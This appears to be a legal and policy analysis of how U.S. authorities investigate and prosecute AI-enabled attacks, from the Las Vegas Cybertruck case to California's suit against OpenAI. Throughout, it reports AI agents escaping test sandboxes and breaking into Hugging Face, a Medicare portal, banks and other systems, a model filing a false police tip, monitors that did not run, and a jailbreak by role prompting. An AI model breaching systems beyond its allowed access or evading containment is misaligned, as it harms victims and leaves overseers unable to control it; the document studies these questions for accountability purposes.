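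Police in Las Vegas learned that the attacker had used ChatGPT only after the attack. On January 1, 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a serving soldier, blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel. He shot himself just before the blast, and several people suffered minor injuries. Local police worked with the FBI and the federal explosives agency. Six days after the attack, police announced that Livelsberger had asked ChatGPT about explosives and ammunition, the Associated Press and other outlets reported. OpenAI said that the chatbot had given information already available on the internet and had warned against illegal acts. The company also said it was helping investigators. Because Livelsberger was already dead, the chats were useful mainly for reconstructing his plan.

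The shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, raised the opposite problem, because the developer had found violent content on the attacker's account months earlier. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people there, most of them at a school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that staff had discussed alerting Canadian police, but the company decided the account did not show a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. It contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after the killings.

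It isn't clear that ChatGPT materially helped with the shooting, so it may not count as an AI-enabled attack. But the case shows how much can depend on a company's private threshold for calling the police. A lower threshold might have led officers to visit the attacker in 2025. It would also send them to many people who were writing fiction, venting or in distress, and some of those visits could end badly. Like the American emergency rule, OpenAI's test focused on urgent physical danger. That is a sensible test for handing over private chats, but it may be too narrow for spotting a plan that takes months.

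### Two incidents that victims heard about months later

When an AI agent acts unprompted, its developer may be the only party able to notice. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

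In a smaller incident in July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) and other press reports describe a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it, which the police called "unacceptable". The site had marked the tip as spam, so it probably wasted little time, but a more convincing tip could have sent detectives after an innocent person.

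In both cases, the response could hardly start until the developer reported the incident. Part of the Philadelphia delay came from slow detection, which a duty to report within hours of discovery would not speed up. Such a duty would help when a company knows about an attack but is still deciding whom to tell. Frontier AI laws require some incident reports, but reporting to a state office does not by itself alert a police department or foreign government whose systems an agent has entered.

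### What a frontier AI regulator could add

A frontier AI regulator that had tested a model could tell responders what the model can do, which safeguards users have bypassed and what records its developer keeps. This would probably matter most in a biological plot, where the FBI has to judge quickly whether the model's instructions would have worked. In a computer intrusion, the urgent facts are more often about the victim's network. Jason Bilnoski, a senior official in the FBI's cyber division, said that attackers still exploit basic security failures even in cases involving AI (Starks, 2026, *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries*). He also said that AI makes attackers faster, which leaves less time to bring in a new agency.

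A regulator could also give developers and their employees somebody to call. In one hypothetical scenario in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), worried employees see the danger but don't know whom to contact. The paper proposed a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise AI emergencies, a dedicated federal emergency unit and regular drills. It also proposed that the government place inspectors inside some AI companies, as nuclear regulators do at power plants. An inspector at OpenAI might have heard about the warnings that staff received in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, but could have misjudged them as the company did.

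The stronger addition would be to let a regulator order a developer to cut off access to a model. A developer can already close one attacker's account, and Anthropic did so without an order. The regulator's power would matter if a developer refused or moved slowly, or if too many people could exploit the same flaw for closing individual accounts to work. In June the federal government used export controls against Anthropic to similar effect. The Congressional Research Service described them as requiring the company to suspend access to a model.

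Such an order would also cut off all lawful users, possibly including the hospital or utility using the model to find the intruder. It could spoil an investigation, since the FBI sometimes learns more by watching a suspect's account than by closing it, and a sudden cut-off alerts the suspect. Before acting, a regulator would therefore need to speak to the FBI and CISA and make sure that the developer had preserved its records.

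A cut-off order would not work against a gang running a downloaded model on rented servers abroad, because the developer could not cut off access to it. The regulator might still know from pre-release tests what the model could do, but the FBI would have to find the servers and get a foreign police force to seize them. The water utility would have to restore its own pumps, with whatever help CISA could provide.

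## Who can be prosecuted

Once the FBI has traced an attack, federal prosecutors have to decide whether anyone committed a crime. If a person directed the attack, it hardly matters that an AI model carried it out. If an AI agent attacked without being told to, prosecutors might prove every step of the break-in and still have nobody to charge, because the main federal law against hacking punishes people who meant to break in.

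### The elements of the offences

For the broadest offence in the CFAA, paragraph (a)(2), prosecutors must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or exceeded his authorisation, and obtained information as a result. According to the statutory text on the federal government's govinfo site, this can be information from "any protected computer", which in practice means nearly any computer connected to the internet. The defendant need not have damaged anything or sold the information.

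Related offences deal with fraud and damage, in wording that appears in the U.S. Code (2008), and with extortion.

| Paragraph | What the defendant did | Required state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Got information through unauthorised access | Intended the access |
| (a)(4) | Furthered a fraud through unauthorised access and gained something of value | Knew of the access and intended to defraud |
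| (a)(5)(A) | Sent code or commands that damaged a computer | Knew of the sending and intended the damage |
| (a)(5)(B) | Caused damage through unauthorised access | Intended the access and was reckless about the damage |
| (a)(5)(C) | Caused damage and loss through unauthorised access | Intended the access |
| (a)(7) | Threatened to damage a computer or expose its data, or demanded money over such damage | Intended to extort |

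A reckless person knows of a serious risk and goes ahead anyway. Paragraph (a)(5)(B) covers people who cause damage recklessly, but only if they intentionally accessed the computer. In 1986 Congress changed "knowingly" to "intentionally" in paragraph (a)(2), partly to protect people who open somebody else's files by accident. No paragraph makes it a crime to carelessly let a program break into a computer.

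The Justice Department's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, a chapter of its manual for federal prosecutors last updated in May 2022, further limits charges of access without authorisation. The defendant must have known at the time the facts that made the access unauthorised. Prosecutors might prove this with evidence of a technical barrier, even one that failed, a message telling the defendant to keep out, or the defendant's own words and behaviour. Breaking the terms of service of a public website is not enough.

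Prosecutors must also consider whether a case is worth bringing. The novelty of an AI-enabled attack would favour charges, because new techniques are a reason for more deterrence under the policy. Hugging Face's stated belief that OpenAI meant no harm might weigh against charges, since prosecutors have to consider the effect on the victim. They should decline a case if the defendant was doing, and meant to do, good-faith security research. But a defendant cannot enforce the policy in court, and the department can change it without asking Congress.

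### Users who give the orders

The man who locked the dental clinic's records is guilty of intentional damage and extortion, whether he wrote the program himself or had a chatbot write it. *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Alston & Bird, treats an AI agent in such a case as a tool and attributes the criminal intent to the person who instructed it. If he used a chatbot, his requests to it would probably be among the best evidence against him.

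Prosecutors still have to find the attacker. In a case Tech Brew (2026) described, a hacker got around Claude's safeguards by repeatedly telling it to act like an elite hacker. Anthropic banned the accounts, but nobody had publicly attributed the attack to a person, group or country.

Intent is harder to prove when instructions are vague, for example if the furniture company told its agent to get the freight firm's prices "by any means". Alston & Bird expect courts to ask whether unauthorised access was a foreseeable result of the instruction. A company that avoids finding out how its agent gets results may be wilfully blind, which the law can treat as knowledge. But the Supreme Court held in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011) that a defendant must both believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Switching off the agent's logs after the first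 complaint might meet that test, but merely failing to read them probably wouldn't.

A direct warning makes the case much easier to prove. In March 2026, as Wu recounts in a commentary, a federal court barred the AI company Perplexity from using its browser agent to help Amazon customers shop. Amazon had expressly withdrawn permission, but the agent kept entering customers' accounts with the customers' consent. According to Alston & Bird, the court thought Amazon likely to succeed on some of its claims, though the order was on hold by July pending an appeal. This was a civil case under the CFAA, so Amazon did not have to prove its claims beyond reasonable doubt. But the Justice Department's policy also treats a clear cease and desist letter as ending authorisation. If the freight firm had sent the furniture company such a letter and the agent's visits had continued, the company could hardly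 claim it didn't know they were unauthorised.

The developer of the misused model would be harder to prosecute. To convict it as an accomplice or conspirator, prosecutors would have to show that it consciously took part in the crime, and Just Security notes that knowledge or passive involvement is not enough. A developer that closes the attacker's account has done roughly the opposite of taking part. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), which compares the liability of users, developers and human helpers, suggests that a developer might be liable for criminal negligence. Prosecutors would need a statute other than the CFAA for that, because the CFAA has no negligence offence.

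State prosecutors may investigate AI companies. In April 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over a fatal shooting at Florida State University (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI*). He wanted to establish whether ChatGPT bore criminal responsibility. Prosecutors need far less evidence to start such an investigation than to win a conviction.

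### Attackers abroad

A gang that breaks into a water utility with a downloaded model commits the same crimes as one that uses a hosted model. Prosecutors can charge either gang but may never get the defendants into court.

Prosecutors often bring charges anyway. The Justice Department's *Countering State-Sponsored and Other Cybercrime* lists an April 2024 case against four Iranian nationals accused of a hacking campaign against more than a dozen American companies and the Treasury and State departments. An indictment makes travel risky for the accused, and occasionally one of them ends up in an American court. Fox News reported that Victoria Dubranova, a Ukrainian woman accused of helping Russian-backed hackers attack critical infrastructure, pleaded not guilty after her extradition to the United States. The State Department was offering up to $10 million for information about others linked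 to one of the groups. The basic charges in both cases would have been the same if the hackers had used a downloaded AI model.

The publisher of an open-weight model is even further removed from the crime than the developer of a hosted one. Publishing weights for anyone to download does not make the publisher part of a particular gang's plan, unless the publisher knew of the plan and meant to help.

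### Attacks nobody ordered

Before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's staff set up the test, switched off the safety filters and started the agents. No one has shown that any of them told the agents to enter Hugging Face or knew at the time that the agents were inside. Prosecutors therefore have no obvious person who intended the access.

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, argued that a charge might still be possible under paragraph (a)(5)(B). A company that disables safeguards on a model built to exploit software flaws, and leaves it some connection to the internet, could be reckless about the damage. But the wording they quote covers someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and then recklessly causes damage. Proving that the company was reckless about the damage would not prove that it intended the access.

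They cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a graduate student whose self-replicating program spread across university, government and military computers. Morris gave the program no directions after releasing it, but he intended it to enter other people's machines and misjudged how much trouble it would cause. The court held that prosecutors had to prove he intended the access, not the damage. *Morris* would therefore help prosecutors against a developer that sent an agent into somebody else's network and lost control of it there, but not much against one that thought the agent was confined to a laboratory. Their other precedent, *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), was a civil case about a software update that the company had deliberately sent to a customer's car.

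OpenAI's employees had reason to expect trouble. The blogger seldo, in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, pointed to a May 2026 paper on the ExploitGym hacking test, whose sixteen authors included OpenAI staff. GPT-5.5 captured 210 "flags", the hidden markers that prove a successful break-in, but 90 did not count because the model had used a flaw other than the assigned one. OpenAI also had the internal warnings of May, June and early July. Alston & Bird thought intent would be hard to prove after a genuinely unexpected attack, but they assumed there had been no similar incident before it, and said that ignored warnings or disabled controls could change the analysis. This evidence gives some support to a claim of recklessness. But using an unexpected flaw in a practice target is very different from breaking into another company, and the CFAA requires more than recklessness.

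Anthropic would be harder to prosecute. Soon after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that its models had entered the production systems of three outside organisations during tests. According to Cohen and colleagues, Anthropic blamed a configuration error that connected the tests to the internet, although the models had been told the tests were offline. Its staff may have been careless, but if they believed there was no connection, they did not knowingly risk an intrusion through it.

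The Justice Department's exception for security research does not settle either case. It covers access to a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a manner designed to avoid harm. OpenAI's agents apparently broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's data. OpenAI's staff were researching security, but they were studying their own models and had no permission to test Hugging Face. Prosecutors would still probably decline the case because they could not prove the staff knew about the access.

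Ryan Calo, a co-director of the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, does not expect a criminal case to succeed. He said a company would have to be at least reckless, which he described as being "substantially certain" that the crime would occur and going ahead anyway. Criminal lawyers would usually call that knowledge, a stricter standard than recklessness. He thinks it will be easier to show that a later attack was foreseeable "now that it's begun to happen".

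### How a company comes to have intent

American courts have long convicted corporations of crimes that require intent. They do this by attributing an employee's acts and state of mind to the employer, under a doctrine called *respondeat superior* (Latin for "let the master answer"). The Supreme Court accepted this approach in 1909, in a case about illegal railway rebates. The employee must have acted within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. The employee can be junior, and the company may be guilty even if its written policy forbade the act.

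If an OpenAI engineer had broken into Hugging Face to improve a test result, prosecutors could therefore have charged both the engineer and OpenAI. When an AI agent breaks in, they have the acts but no employee's intent to attribute to the company. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that corporate liability in general presupposes a guilty human whose intent the law can assign to the company. The CFAA begins with the word "whoever", which federal law defines to include companies as well as individuals, but not software. An AI agent may well pursue goals and plan a break-in, but no court has held that its plan counts as a company's intent.

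Prosecutors could try to combine what several employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court let a jury add together what different employees knew, so that the bank could not escape liability by dividing up its work. Other courts have been wary of this, particularly where a crime requires intent. In OpenAI's case, one team had seen agents reach the internet and another was running the hacking tests. Their combined knowledge might show that the company knew the containment was unreliable, but it would not show that anyone meant to enter Hugging Face.

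Prosecutors may also charge the person most directly involved in an incident. After an Uber self-driving test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and charged the safety driver, as *Operational Agency* recounts. At an AI company, they could charge an on-call engineer who dismissed an alert, rather than the executives who decided how much to test the system and how many people would monitor it. Charging the engineer would be a poor way to improve safety, since it would give staff good reason to avoid monitoring duty.

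### Ohm, Bailey and Kajunju

At a Senate hearing around the start of October, Georgetown University law professor Paul Ohm suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the long reports about events involving the company that summer. He said the result would read like an indictment containing "the defendant's own confession of guilt". *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) presents this remark alongside the views of several practitioners who disagreed about the CFAA.

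Ohm is right about the conduct. The law firm Mishcon de Reya also concluded that the agents' use of stolen credentials and retrieval of data would probably violate the CFAA if a human had done the same. But changing "agent" to "employee" also adds a human mental state, the element prosecutors lack. His comparison works better as a criticism of the law, because a company that replaces staff with agents also reduces its exposure to criminal charges, and Congress could reasonably object to that.

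Leonard Bailey used to head the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department section that prosecutors must consult before bringing CFAA charges. He told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today". He seems to be right on the public facts about Hugging Face, because both the wording of the Act and the department's policy support his view. That could change if investigators found messages showing that an employee noticed the intrusion in progress and let it continue. Even then, a defence lawyer would argue that failing to stop the agents was not the same as accessing the computers.

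Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, argued that only the first company could say it didn't know its agents might do this. He thinks that after a second, third or fourth incident, the next one is at least "knowing". This is a strong argument about risk, but knowing that agents sometimes escape is different from knowing that they will escape in a particular test. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests and agents escape from 80 of them. Its staff should expect more escapes, but they could honestly believe that any given test will stay contained. If agents had escaped from eight of the last ten runs of one test, and staff ran it again unchanged, a jury might well conclude that they knew the agents would escape.

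Even proof of knowledge might not be enough under a statute that uses the word "intentionally". Kajunju's argument is stronger in a civil suit for negligence, where a court asks what a company ought to have foreseen. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue similarly about civil liability that, because of published incidents, a company using agents knows or ought to know that such harm can happen, even if it could not predict the details.

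### Section 4 of the executive order

The president's instruction to prioritise AI-enabled hacking, in section 4 of Executive Order 14409, also covers anyone who uses AI during a break-in to further another crime. The White House's published text mentions "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data" that someone then uses for a criminal or unlawful purpose.

The order creates no new offence, so prosecutors still have to prove intent under the CFAA. Forkast argued that the order assumes agents are tools that people use, and the word "employing" supports that reading. That description fits the man with the ransomware much better than OpenAI. But Cohen and colleagues warned companies that the order increased their risk of criminal liability, and advised them to record their reasons before reducing any safeguard.

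By early December, no federal prosecution of an AI developer over an agent's intrusion had become public, and the Justice Department did not appear to have attributed any case to section 4. Alston & Bird had found no criminal CFAA case about autonomous hacking by the end of July. Prosecutors have brought cases in which people used AI, and they did not need the order to do so. In May, a month before Trump signed it, a jury convicted Sohaib Akhter of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, according to the Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*. The case concerned the deletion of government databases, and prosecutors had alleged that Akhter's brother asked an AI tool how to clear the logs afterwards.

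### Arizona's criminal investigation

Arizona opened the first known criminal investigation of developers over unprompted attacks. Its attorney general, Kris Mayes, announced that she was investigating OpenAI and other AI companies over the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents". PYMNTS's *OpenAI Faces Investigation in Arizona Over Rogue AI Agents* (2026) dates the announcement to November 18, 2026. Claims Journal's *Arizona Investigating OpenAI, Others Over Possible Rogue Agents* (2026) reports that she would not name the other companies or the banks. Her office was looking at whether somebody was breaking state law on an ongoing basis. She has not announced charges, and very little is public about what the agents did.

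Arizona's hacking law sets a slightly easier standard for her to prove than the CFAA. Under the Arizona Legislature's *13-2316. Computer tampering; venue; forfeiture; classification*, a person who acts without authority commits a felony by "knowingly accessing" any computer. The Arizona Legislature's *13-105. Definitions* treats people as acting knowingly if they are aware of what they are doing, even if they don't know that it is unlawful. A developer that didn't know its agent was inside a bank would still not meet this standard.

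The bigger difference is that Arizona has a separate offence of "recklessly disrupting or causing the disruption of" computer services. Unlike paragraph (a)(5)(B) of the CFAA, it does not require intentional access. Prosecutors could argue that managers knew agents had escaped before, ran more tests without fixing the cause, and so recklessly caused a bank's systems to fail. The offence is normally a class 4 felony, but it is a class 2 felony, the state's second most serious class, if the target is critical infrastructure. The Arizona Legislature's *13-2301. Definitions* includes financial institutions in that category.

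This theory requires a disruption, but Mayes spoke only of infiltration, and an agent that quietly copied account records might not have disrupted anything. The theory also requires an act by a person, because Arizona's criminal code defines an "act" as a bodily movement. Prosecutors would have to rely on a human decision, such as starting a test or leaving it running. The defence would reply that the developer was entitled to start a test on its own computers, so nobody acted "without authority".

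Prosecutors would then have to connect the crime to the company. The Arizona Legislature's *13-305. Criminal liability of enterprises; definitions* makes a company guilty if its directors or a senior manager committed, authorised or "recklessly tolerated" the conduct. For felonies, a junior employee's act makes the company guilty only if the statute defining the crime imposes liability on companies, whereas federal prosecutors can generally rely on any employee's act. An AI agent is not the company's "agent" under the Arizona statute, because that word covers officers, employees and other persons authorised to act for the company. But if executives received reports of escaped agents and let the tests continue, that would come fairly close to the reckless toleration Mayes would need to find.

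If a defendant is convicted, the court must order the forfeiture of any computer system that the defendant owned or exclusively used and that served as an instrument of the crime. An AI developer might lose part of a data centre, and the parties would probably argue at length about which machines qualified.

### Changing the law

Some of the people Johnson interviewed wanted new legislation, but no detailed proposal to rewrite the CFAA for AI agents appears to have attracted much attention. Bailey doubted that an amendment would help, because such laws are supposed to be technology-neutral. But Congress could pass a technology-neutral amendment that makes it a crime to recklessly cause unauthorised access by any automated program, whether an AI agent or a conventional worm that escaped from a laboratory.

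A recklessness offence would partly burden people doing useful work, including security researchers who run programs that scan thousands of computers and small companies that use agents they did not build and cannot inspect. It would spare those who didn't know of the risk, but it could frighten others into testing less or keeping fewer records of what they found. Limiting the crime to serious damage would reduce this problem, but it would also exempt a developer whose agents broke into a bank's systems and only viewed what was there.

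Congress or a state could instead create a duty and punish those who fail to perform it. Arizona already holds a company guilty of an offence that consists of failing "to discharge a specific duty imposed by law". Federal food and drug law goes further and can hold individual executives guilty. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse because he had the authority to prevent the violation and hadn't done so. If a statute required developers to contain dangerous tests, or to stop them after an escape, prosecutors could charge a breach of that duty without having to show that anyone meant to hack a bank.

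## What state attorneys general and the FTC can do

A state attorney general can sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack without proving that anyone at the company meant to break in. This is probably a large part of why civil enforcers have moved faster in public than federal prosecutors. Miller (2026) reported in *US federal, state officials fighting AI cyber threats with existing laws* that panellists at an August conference in Colorado described attorneys general applying privacy and consumer protection laws to AI incidents.

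### Subpoenas before a lawsuit

An attorney general usually starts by demanding documents. In California, the office can issue an investigative subpoena before filing suit or having probable cause to believe that anyone broke the law. If a company refuses to comply, the office can ask a judge to enforce the subpoena. It needs to show only that it has authority to investigate the subject and that the demand is reasonably specific and relevant. A company that disobeys the judge's order can be punished for contempt of court.

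This is a low bar, and some demands are very broad. Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI for "all potentially relevant documents, data, and information", according to its Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Companies can object that a demand is too broad or covers confidential advice from their lawyers, and these disputes can take months.

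### Unfair and deceptive practices

Every state has a consumer protection law against deceptive business practices. California's is the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, which bans practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. The state has to prove only one of the three.

"Fraudulent" has an unusually broad meaning here. The state must show that a practice was likely to deceive members of the public. It doesn't have to show that the company knew a statement was false, or that any customer believed it and lost money.

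To prove an unlawful practice, the state has to prove a violation of some other law, including any knowledge or intent that law requires. The non-profit LASST relied on California's anti-hacking statute in this way in its suit against OpenAI. The state therefore faces part of the difficulty that federal prosecutors face under the CFAA, although the standard of proof is lower.

Unfairness is the least predictable of the three because California courts have not settled on one test for it in consumer cases. Some judges weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness, while others look for a conflict with a policy the legislature has adopted.

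If the state wins, a judge can order the company to change its behaviour, return money it took from customers and pay civil penalties. The UCL does not allow damages, so Hugging Face would have to bring its own suit to recover the cost of cleaning up after the attack.

### California's complaint against OpenAI

Bonta's office makes two claims, one under the UCL and one for public nuisance under section 3494 of the Civil Code. It is suing both the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit company the foundation controls. In the complaint's caption, the office asks for abatement (an order to remove a nuisance), an injunction, civil penalties and other equitable relief. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, reported instead that the state wants monetary damages.

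The deception argument concerns OpenAI's safety assurances. According to the state, OpenAI told customers and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) secure enough to keep them from doing damage outside. The state alleges that the company instead broke its internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models.

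To prove this, the state's lawyers can compare OpenAI's public statements with its internal records. Four months before the suit, the National Law Review's *No Single AI Rulebook but Plenty of Investigators* (2026) advised AI companies to expect this comparison and warned that investigators could use investor communications, terms of service and public testimony as well as advertisements. Some of the evidence is already public. OpenAI acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident", as quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the company's restructuring.

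A deception case would depend largely on the exact wording of OpenAI's assurances. The missing monitors would be strong evidence if the company said that it constantly watched its experimental models, but much weaker evidence if it described only the safeguards on released products.

OpenAI could also argue that the First Amendment protects its statements about safety. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court let a UCL suit proceed over Nike's public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories, because Nike was making factual claims about its own business to potential customers. A statement that OpenAI's test environment is secure looks fairly similar, but an essay about the long-term dangers of AI would be much harder to treat as advertising.

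The admission of more than 80 losses of control supports both claims, because it suggests that OpenAI could have foreseen the next escape and that the danger is continuing. The complaint's introduction describes attacks on code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases holding health information, as well as an attack on OpenAI itself, in which agents gained administrator access to critical systems. But the introduction doesn't define a loss of control, and some of the incidents may have been minor.

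The complaint accuses OpenAI of obstruction, but that is not one of the two claims in its caption. The state says OpenAI refused to give detailed information about every incident it knew of, though the figure of 80 did come from the company. Suing gives Bonta's office stronger ways to get the rest, including questioning employees under oath and having a judge settle disputes over documents.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, Barmann reported. Pusateri also said the company had worked constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so. His complaint has some merit, because Anthropic's and Meta's models have also entered other organisations' systems, according to Not For Private Gain. But it could backfire as a legal defence, because OpenAI can hardly call the attack unforeseeable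 if every major lab knew about the problem.

SB 53 does not appear in the complaint's caption or introduction. The state could still use a breach of SB 53 as the basis for an unlawful-practice claim under the UCL, for instance if OpenAI made a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. But it can win on deception or nuisance without showing that OpenAI broke any AI statute.

### Counting violations

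The UCL has long capped penalties at $2,500 per violation, while SB 53 allows up to $1 million, so the state would need 400 UCL violations to match the maximum for one SB 53 violation. How hard that would be depends on what a court counts as a violation, which is unsettled for attacks by AI agents.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control during testing | 80 | $200,000 |
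| Each recorded action inside Hugging Face | 17,613 | About $44 million |
| Each Californian who saw a misleading statement (hypothetical figure) | 1 million | $2.5 billion |

California courts decide case by case how to count violations. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a case about misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, the trial judge counted individual communications and imposed a $1,250 penalty for each. An appeals court removed the penalties for sales conversations because the state had not proved what the sales staff said, but it upheld about $302 million in penalties.

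Counting OpenAI's statements in a similar way could produce a very large penalty. Counting the agents' actions would be harder to justify, because an agent may take several steps to copy one file. Judges must consider how serious, persistent and wilful the misconduct was, as well as the company's assets, so they need not impose the maximum.

### Public nuisance

Under California law, a nuisance includes anything that harms people's health or interferes with the free use of property. The nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state must prove that the interference is substantial and unreasonable, and that the defendant helped cause it. A judge can then order the defendant to remove the danger or pay for its removal.

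California's most useful precedent is a lead paint case. Ten cities and counties sued paint companies, and in *People v. ConAgra* (2017) an appeals court upheld a finding of nuisance against three of them. The companies were liable because they, or firms they had taken over, had promoted the paint for use inside homes while knowing that lead was dangerous. Making and selling it would not have been enough. The trial judge had ordered them to put $1.15 billion into a fund for removing the paint. The appeals court limited the remedy to homes built before 1951, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019, about 19 years after the case began.

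Bonta's office seems to have this standard in mind when it accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing advanced models without adequate safeguards. If the state can show that managers knew agents were escaping but kept running the tests, it would have comparable evidence of knowledge and deliberate action.

Oklahoma brought a similar claim over opioids and lost. A trial judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million, but the state's Supreme Court threw out the judgment in 2021. It held that nuisance law did not cover the manufacture, marketing and sale of lawful products. The court worried about holding companies responsible indefinitely for goods they no longer controlled.

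The Oklahoma ruling does not bind California judges, and its reasoning about control helps OpenAI very little. OpenAI was running the agents itself, had not sold them to anyone, and could have stopped the test. A lack of control would be a much stronger argument for the publisher of an open-weight model that a gang had downloaded.

OpenAI has a better argument about whether the attack affected the public. Lead paint was still on the walls of many homes when that case came to trial, whereas the Hugging Face attack lasted less than three days and its direct victim was one company. California answers that any computer connected to the internet could be at risk from the next escape. A court would have to decide whether such a widespread risk is enough, or whether the state must show that OpenAI has already affected a considerable number of people. The other incidents would help the state here,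 especially if they affected systems that many Californians use.

If the state wins, abatement would be a practical problem too. A judge would have to decide what makes a test of a dangerous model safe enough to run, which is harder than ordering a contractor to remove paint from a wall. OpenAI disabled the test involved in July, so it may also argue that nothing is left to abate.

### Data security law

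Data security law may expose the victim of an attack to legal action, as well as the attacker. California requires businesses to take reasonable measures to protect certain personal information they hold about residents. Many other states have similar laws, and all of them require companies to notify people after certain breaches. An attorney general must generally prove that a company held protected information and failed to take reasonable care of it, or told people about a breach too late. A court can order better security and, under most of these laws, impose penalties.

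If OpenAI's agents had copied Californians' personal data from Hugging Face, investigators might therefore have asked Hugging Face why a password or server was exposed. The same law would apply to OpenAI if the agents reached personal data in OpenAI's own systems. Not For Private Gain reported that the agents read hundreds of credentials stored in those systems, but a list of machine passwords may contain no personal information.

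These laws are also among the few civil tools that work when the attacker uses a model regulators can't reach. An attorney general can't do much about a gang abroad but can make a careless company protect its customers' records. That may be hard on a small business facing an attacker far more capable than the ones its security was built for. Courts will have to decide how much AI changes what counts as reasonable care.

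### OpenAI's promises of 2025

California has additional power over OpenAI because the company began as a charity, and the state's attorney general, Bonta, supervises charitable assets. When OpenAI wanted to reorganise its for-profit business in 2025, it needed Bonta not to object. His office investigated for about a year and a half, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), and obtained concessions. The non-profit kept control of the company and received about 26 percent of its value, or $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

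The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records the concessions. The most relevant to AI-enabled attacks are these:

- On safety and security issues, directors of the for-profit company must consider only OpenAI's mission and may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The non-profit's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety during development as well as after release. It can require precautions, up to halting a model's release.
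- Senior company officials must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, or more often if needed, and OpenAI must give the office timely information about its operations.
- The non-profit must give 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a move out of California.

Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, set similar conditions. It required that, within a year, at least two of the non-profit's directors, including the chair of the safety committee, not sit on the company's board, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

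The quarterly meetings come closer to supervision than anything in the UCL, because the office can ask about a risky test before it hurts anyone. No public evidence suggests that Bonta's staff learned of the May and June escapes at these meetings. The memorandum does not expressly require OpenAI to report such an incident by any deadline.

The state would enforce the memorandum in San Francisco Superior Court, which has jurisdiction over disputes under it. The memorandum has no schedule of fines, so the state would probably ask the judge to order OpenAI to keep its promises. OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the attorney general's written consent. But the state would find it hard to prove that directors broke the mission-only rule, because they could vote to continue a test for commercial reasons and record only safety reasons in the minutes.

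Not For Private Gain examined the results in September 2026. Its members had opposed the restructuring but gave OpenAI some credit. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, had testified in court that the committee twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and met no resistance. But the group found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff, and OpenAI had not yet named the second director who would sit only on the non-profit's board. It was also unclear whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes.

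Bonta could bring a separate case over these promises, but the caption of the November complaint lists only the UCL and the nuisance statute. The memorandum covers only OpenAI, so if Anthropic or Google loses control of an agent, Bonta will have to start with a subpoena.

### The FTC

For the FTC, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. To show that a practice is unfair, the FTC has to prove three things:

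1. It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
3. Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury.

The second element looks easy to prove in the Hugging Face attack, because Hugging Face's users could do nothing about a test they had never heard of. The injury would be harder to show if the agents took little or nothing belonging to those users. OpenAI could argue under the third element that hacking tests benefit everyone by revealing what a model can do before criminals get hold of it. The FTC could reply that a properly isolated test would reveal most of the same information without the attack.

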